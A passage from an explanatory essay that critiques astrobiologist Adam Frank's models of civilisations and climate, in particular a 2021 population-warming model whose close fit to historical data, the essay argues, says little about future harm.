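His team chose Easter Island partly because many studies indicated that its people had used up their resources and starved. Most recent research suggests that this did not happen.

Frank defends modelling things nobody has seen by comparing it to work on the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. The comparison works fairly well for planets, since scientists understand the physics of climate and can test it on Mars and Venus. It works much less well for societies, because there is no comparable theory of how they respond to damage.

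Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, added a climate model and fitted their equations to the Earth's record since 1820. In their model, warming lowers the yearly growth rate of the population by

R₀ × (warming ÷ 5)²

where R₀ is the growth rate before industry and warming is in degrees Celsius. The fit to two centuries of population and temperature is close. But at today's warming of about 1.4 degrees, the formula gives a reduction of only 8 per cent of R₀. If R₀ was about 0.4 per cent a year, warming has slowed growth by about 0.03 percentage points, which is far too little to detect in population records. The close fit is therefore almost no evidence about how many people further warming would kill.

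The 5 in the formula is also an assumption, based on the range of warming that climate scientists usually consider. If it were 3, the same warming would do almost three times as much harm. Nothing in the model removes carbon dioxide from the air, and the civilisation never changes its fuel, so the planet keeps warming for as long as anyone is alive. Savitch and colleagues leave the civilisation's response and its timing to future work.
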